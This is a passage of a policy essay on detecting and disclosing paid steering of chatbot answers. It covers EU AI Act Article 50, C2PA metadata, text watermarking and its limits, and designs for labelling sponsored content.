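Paid steering leaves the clearest evidence. The association and the operator each have a copy of the contract, the invoice and the bank record, so either can expose the other. The operator also has the instruction. Even if the parties disguised the payment as a data licence, they would still have to tell an engineer what the landlords wanted. Once the regulator has the instruction, it can use Liu's method to measure how much the answers changed as a result.

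Source seeding leaves incomplete evidence. The association's contract with its content firm would prove that landlords paid for the articles, and Clock Tower X's filings show how much such a document can reveal. But the contract wouldn't prove that the articles changed what a particular renter read. The operator might have logs of the pages the chatbot retrieved for each answer, but it wasn't part of the deal and may have deleted them. Investigators would have to obtain records from unconnected companies, and the retrieval logs wouldn't include pages the model absorbed in training.

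When the owner of an AI company steers its answers, there is no payment to trace because there is no buyer, invoice or contract. An owner who dislikes rent control can tell an engineer so in conversation. If the instruction was written into a system prompt or a message, the European Commission could request it when examining the risks of a very large service, and the FTC could do so if it adopted its draft policy on ideological slants. A law that applies only to paid persuasion gives nobody a reason to request it. If the slant came from training and nobody intended it, there may be no document to find.

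## Labels that say content was made by AI

AI companies already mark their output, as EU law now requires, and these marks can reliably show that a machine produced a text. They are a poor substitute for the contract behind a paid answer, which is hard to find. A renter who asks ChatGPT about rent control knows that a machine is answering her, and she wouldn't learn from the mark that landlords had paid for the answer's emphasis. The marks are more useful once the answer leaves the chat window, and engineers could extend the marking systems to include a sponsor's name.

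### How the marks work

*Signed metadata* is information attached to a file. The best-known standard, C2PA, is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. A tool that follows the standard creates a record of what made the file and how it was later edited. It also calculates a short code from the file's contents, which changes if the contents do, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

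The record has to be stored in a file. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with EU law, classifies PDFs, Word documents and HTML files as containers that can hold metadata. Text in a chat window is *free-form* text, which can't hold metadata, so if the renter copies ChatGPT's paragraph into an email, no record goes with it.

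A *watermark* is a statistical pattern in the words, so it remains when the text is copied. Camargo points out that watermarking changes word probabilities in the same way as paid steering. A sponsor would pay to have "supply" favoured, whereas a watermark favours words that a secret key selects more or less at random. In one common scheme, the software uses the key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into two groups at every step, and favours one group. A detector that has the key repeats the split and counts the words from the favoured groups.

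Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens from the 50% expected by chance to 65%. A 200-word answer has about 270 tokens, so it would contain about 175 favoured tokens instead of 135. In unmarked text, the count typically differs from 135 by about 8, the standard deviation (√(270 × 0.5 × 0.5)). A count of 175 is almost five standard deviations above 135, and fewer than one unmarked text in a million would reach it.

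If the renter quotes a single paragraph of 70 tokens, the detector finds about 45 favoured tokens, compared with an expected 35 in unmarked text. Roughly one unmarked paragraph in a hundred would score that high by chance. If someone rewrites the whole answer and only a third of the pattern remains, about one unmarked text in twenty would match its score.

The percentages are invented, but they help explain the code's cautious rules. The code treats 200 tokens, or about 150 words, as the shortest text that current methods can watermark with even basic reliability, and it exempts anything shorter. Companies must watermark longer free-form text. Because the detector's results could mislead the public, companies may restrict it to verified experts such as journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators, so the renter might not be able to check the answer herself.

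Companies that sign the code must also test their watermarks against paraphrasing, inserted characters and translation into another language and back. They run their own tests because there is no agreed benchmark yet, and the code requires robustness only as far as technically feasible.

The simplest mark is a *visible label*, such as the EU's new "AI generated" icon, but anyone who copies the text can leave the label out.

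| Mark | Whole answer copied | One paragraph quoted | Answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Disappears, unless the file itself travels | Disappears | Disappears |
| Watermark | Remains, if the text is long enough | Weak, or too short to read | Weak or gone |
| Visible label | Remains only if the person copies it too | Same | Same |

Paraphrasing by another AI can replace a watermark as well as weaken it. If the landlords' content firm used a model to write its article, the article might carry that model's watermark. When ChatGPT retrieves the article and rewords its points, the new text carries OpenAI's watermark and little or nothing of the old one. A sponsorship notice usually disappears at the same step.

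### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. For text, it requires a notice to people who talk to an AI, hidden marks in what the AI writes, and visible labels on some published articles.

A company that provides a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this exception is narrow and doesn't cover a chatbot open to the general public if its users include children or others who might not realise they are dealing with an AI. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when asked about its nature, but there is no matching duty to answer truthfully when asked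 whether anybody paid.

The guidelines come closer to addressing sponsorship when they discuss *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks such as booking, buying or handling correspondence. Agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. A bot that texts renters for the landlords' association arguably fits this description, so it should name the association. That would help fill a gap in the EU's political advertising regulation, which doesn't require a label on a campaign chatbot that the association runs itself.

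However, it is a weak basis for a sponsor notice. Article 50 itself requires only the notice about AI, and the duty falls on the company that provides the system, which may not know who its customers' clients are. Applying the rule to paid steering would also be a stretch. When a renter asks ChatGPT a question, the operator would argue that the chatbot is acting for her and that the landlords only influenced how it did so.

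The marking duty requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output in a form that software can read and to make a detector available. Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before Article 50 was due to apply. According to Garrigues, another law firm, the amending law gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the delay didn't cover the other two duties, the chatbot notice and the labels on deepfakes. ChatGPT was on the market before August, so the duty to mark its output took effect only days ago.

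The last duty requires anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that they did so. Those matters include local politics, so an AI-written article on rent control would normally be covered. A chatbot's answer would not, because the European Commission doesn't regard text as published if only the person who prompted it can see it. The Commission's example is a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, which is almost the same as the renter's situation.

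Even the article can avoid the label if a person reviews it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A knowledgeable person must examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check or a review by a second AI system isn't enough. But an article with three accurate sentences about landlords and half a sentence about tenants would pass a fact-check, so the landlords' content firm could pay an editor to review each article and leave the label off.

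The firm would then have to publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility. A reporter could start with those details, but they would normally lead to the firm, not its client. The association has no labelling duty of its own if it only commissions the articles and leaves decisions about AI to the firm.

Breaching Article 50 can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the marking section. The list doesn't include Perplexity or xAI, which makes Grok. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the law, and the Commission explains that they must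 persuade national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

### A mark of origin on a paid answer

If OpenAI took the landlords' $50,000 and told ChatGPT to lead with housing supply, it could still comply fully with Article 50. The renter would see a notice that she was talking to an AI, the answer would contain a watermark, and a journalist with access to the detector could confirm that ChatGPT wrote it. An answer that nobody had paid for would have the same notice and watermark, so they couldn't help anyone tell which answer was paid for.

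This limit is intentional. The European Commission explains that marking focuses on how content came into existence and its artificial origin, "not on who created the content", and advises providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects the many people who use AI to write things they would rather not sign. The Commission's code adds that the visible label isn't meant to help people judge whether content is trustworthy.

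In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, an AI label did not change a chatbot's persuasive effect. This is evidence against one possible defense of such labels, that people are more careful when they know a machine wrote something, whoever paid for it. Better watermarks would not help either, because even a perfect one would only confirm that the answer came from AI, which the renter knew before she asked.

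California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text. China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, cover text as well, and require visible notices and hidden file data that identifies the service provider. Neither requires naming anyone who paid to influence the content.

In August 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio and television, proposed that stations announce when a political ad contains AI-generated material. EPIC, a privacy group, supported the idea in its *Comment on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) but objected that a single vague announcement would not distinguish an AI-written jingle from a fake recording of a candidate. EPIC wanted stations to describe what the AI had made and to record any watermarks in the public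 files they already keep on political ads.

Broadcasters already have to identify an ad's sponsor, so the AI notice would have added to that disclosure. Under Article 50, a chatbot's answer would carry only the AI notice, with no sponsor identified.

### When the answer leaves the chat

The case for labelling is much stronger when people don't know that AI wrote what they are reading. Suppose the renter pastes ChatGPT's answer into a neighbourhood group without saying where she got it. Her neighbours may take it for the view of someone who has read up on the subject. EU law doesn't require her to label it, because the duty exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their result doesn't settle whether AI labels are useful in social media feeds, where users may not know who or what produced a post.

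Here a watermark could help an investigator. If a local newspaper received forty letters against rent control in a week, and a detector found that one company's model had written most of them, its reporters would have a reason to ask who was organising the campaign. They would still need to be careful, because people on either side may honestly use AI to improve their letters. EPIC also cites University of Maryland research that found ways to remove watermarks from images and to insert false ones, so someone could use a false watermark to discredit an opponent.

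Labels could also help against source seeding. If a model wrote the Hanover Institute's 124 reports and nobody reviewed them properly, Article 50 would require a label on any that the publisher aimed at readers in the EU. The label wouldn't identify the client, but visitors who learned that a machine had written half a million words would think differently about the "institute".

Marks could also help connect an answer with a payment. The code encourages companies to record the name of the AI system, its provider and the time of generation. For text, it also allows them to keep a searchable log of what their systems wrote. An investigator who had a copy of an answer and its time of generation could check whether the landlords' instruction was active when the renter asked her question, but she would still need the operator's records for the dates of the instruction.

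The code makes both the extra details and the log optional. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, objected in its response to the second draft. It proposed requiring information about the tools, models and operations behind a piece of content, separate from personal data that could expose the people involved. The final code still only encourages companies to include the technical information.

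That distinction would suit sponsorship, because the name of an association that paid to influence thousands of answers isn't a user's private information. A rule could require the name without identifying the renter. Some of the technology already exists. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, interprets the code's metadata provisions as referring to C2PA and to CAWG, a related specification that lets named people and organisations attach signed statements. The code also requires detectors to display any additional information they find in a mark, so if the metadata named the landlords, the detector's result would have to include them.

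However, metadata would carry the payer's name only in files, such as a PDF of the conversation. An operator could use a separate watermark key for each sponsor, so that the pattern in the words identified the payer, but this would have the same problems with length and paraphrasing. The code also advises companies to leave "business-sensitive information" out of their metadata, and an operator that had sold the landlords a slant in its answers would certainly treat the contract as business-sensitive.

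### Recording the sponsor

Recording the payment where it enters the system would be more direct. Several designs do this, and each depends on different people to cooperate.

| Design | What the operator must do | What the sponsor or publisher must do |
|---|---|---|
| Insert ads separately from the answer | Write the answer first, then add and label the ads | Submit fixed text in advance |
| Tag paid items in the model's input | Keep each tag with its item and display it | Fill in the tag honestly |
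| Show funding beside cited sources | Read funding notices and print them next to the links | Publish the payer's name in a form software can read |
| Tag the paid instruction | Show the payer's name on every answer the instruction affects | Give the true payer's name in the contract |

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* proposes the version of the first design that most clearly separates ads from the answer. The model writes a complete answer without ads, and the software then places ads between passages without changing the answer's sentences or their order. Advertisers write the ads beforehand, so the operator can screen them, and the software can identify exactly where each one begins and ends.

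Advertisers bid on broad subjects and never see the user's question. The software estimates how likely each gap is to concern each subject, and calculates what it is worth to an advertiser:

value of a gap ≈ sum over subjects of (advertiser's bid × probability that the gap concerns that subject)

If the association bids 10 cents on housing and 2 cents on local politics, and the gap after a paragraph on rents is 70% likely to concern housing and 20% likely to concern politics, the gap is worth 7.4 cents to it. In a simulation, an auction among 100,000 advertisers for 100 gaps took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop, so the time an auction takes doesn't justify blending ads into the text.

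Users might not welcome even these ads. In a small survey of 48 people for the same paper, 64.6% rated ads in AI answers as unacceptable and 4.2% as acceptable. More than a third raised worries about trust and objectivity, including hidden ads. The design addresses those worries as long as the operator keeps the two systems apart. It gives the landlords an honest way to buy a labelled paragraph, but it doesn't stop an operator from also selling them the rest of the answer.

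Tags can be added earlier, to the material the model reads. The tag that Pouryousef and colleagues proposed for AI agents' tools would identify the advertiser, the commercial relationship, the reason for choosing the item and where its link leads. They found some support for using separate data fields. Ads that already used them disclosed an average of 3 of the 5 pieces of information the researchers looked for, compared with about 1.2 for ads that relied on markers in the text. However, using a separate field automatically discloses two of the five.

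The same idea could work for web pages, because retrieval software could copy a page's tag to every passage it takes. Getting content firms to tag their pages honestly is a bigger problem. If a firm leaves the tag off an article on the harms of rent control, the software has nothing to check, because the article's links contain no commission code.

Public registers could supply some of the sponsor information that web pages leave out. Clock Tower X's filings identify its websites and its client, Israel, so a chatbot could name Israel next to a link even if the retrieved passage didn't include the notice. In a city referendum with no such filings, the chatbot would depend on the publisher to disclose the sponsor.

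A funding notice beside each source would also need a narrow test, because almost every publisher gets money from somewhere. The test could be, for example, whether someone paid for that particular page or whether the site works for a client. Readers might also assume that a link without a notice is independent, which would reward the landlords for hiding their involvement.

None of these three designs can label a slant, because a slanted answer contains no separate paid item. But the operator's system often does contain one, either an instruction or a ranking rule. The operator could attach the landlords' name to the instruction to lead with supply. Whenever the software loaded that instruction, it would print a fixed line below the answer naming the landlords, so disclosure wouldn't depend on the model mentioning them. This would also settle which answers to label, because the instruction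 plays a part in every answer written under it, even one that would have come out the same without it.

If the operator had instead trained the slant into the model, the software would have no instruction to detect, and the operator would have to put the notice on every answer about the subject. An operator could also leave the name off. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr similarly point out that notices of a chatbot's purpose depend on what the company behind it reports, and they conclude that such notices should be binding and open to audit.
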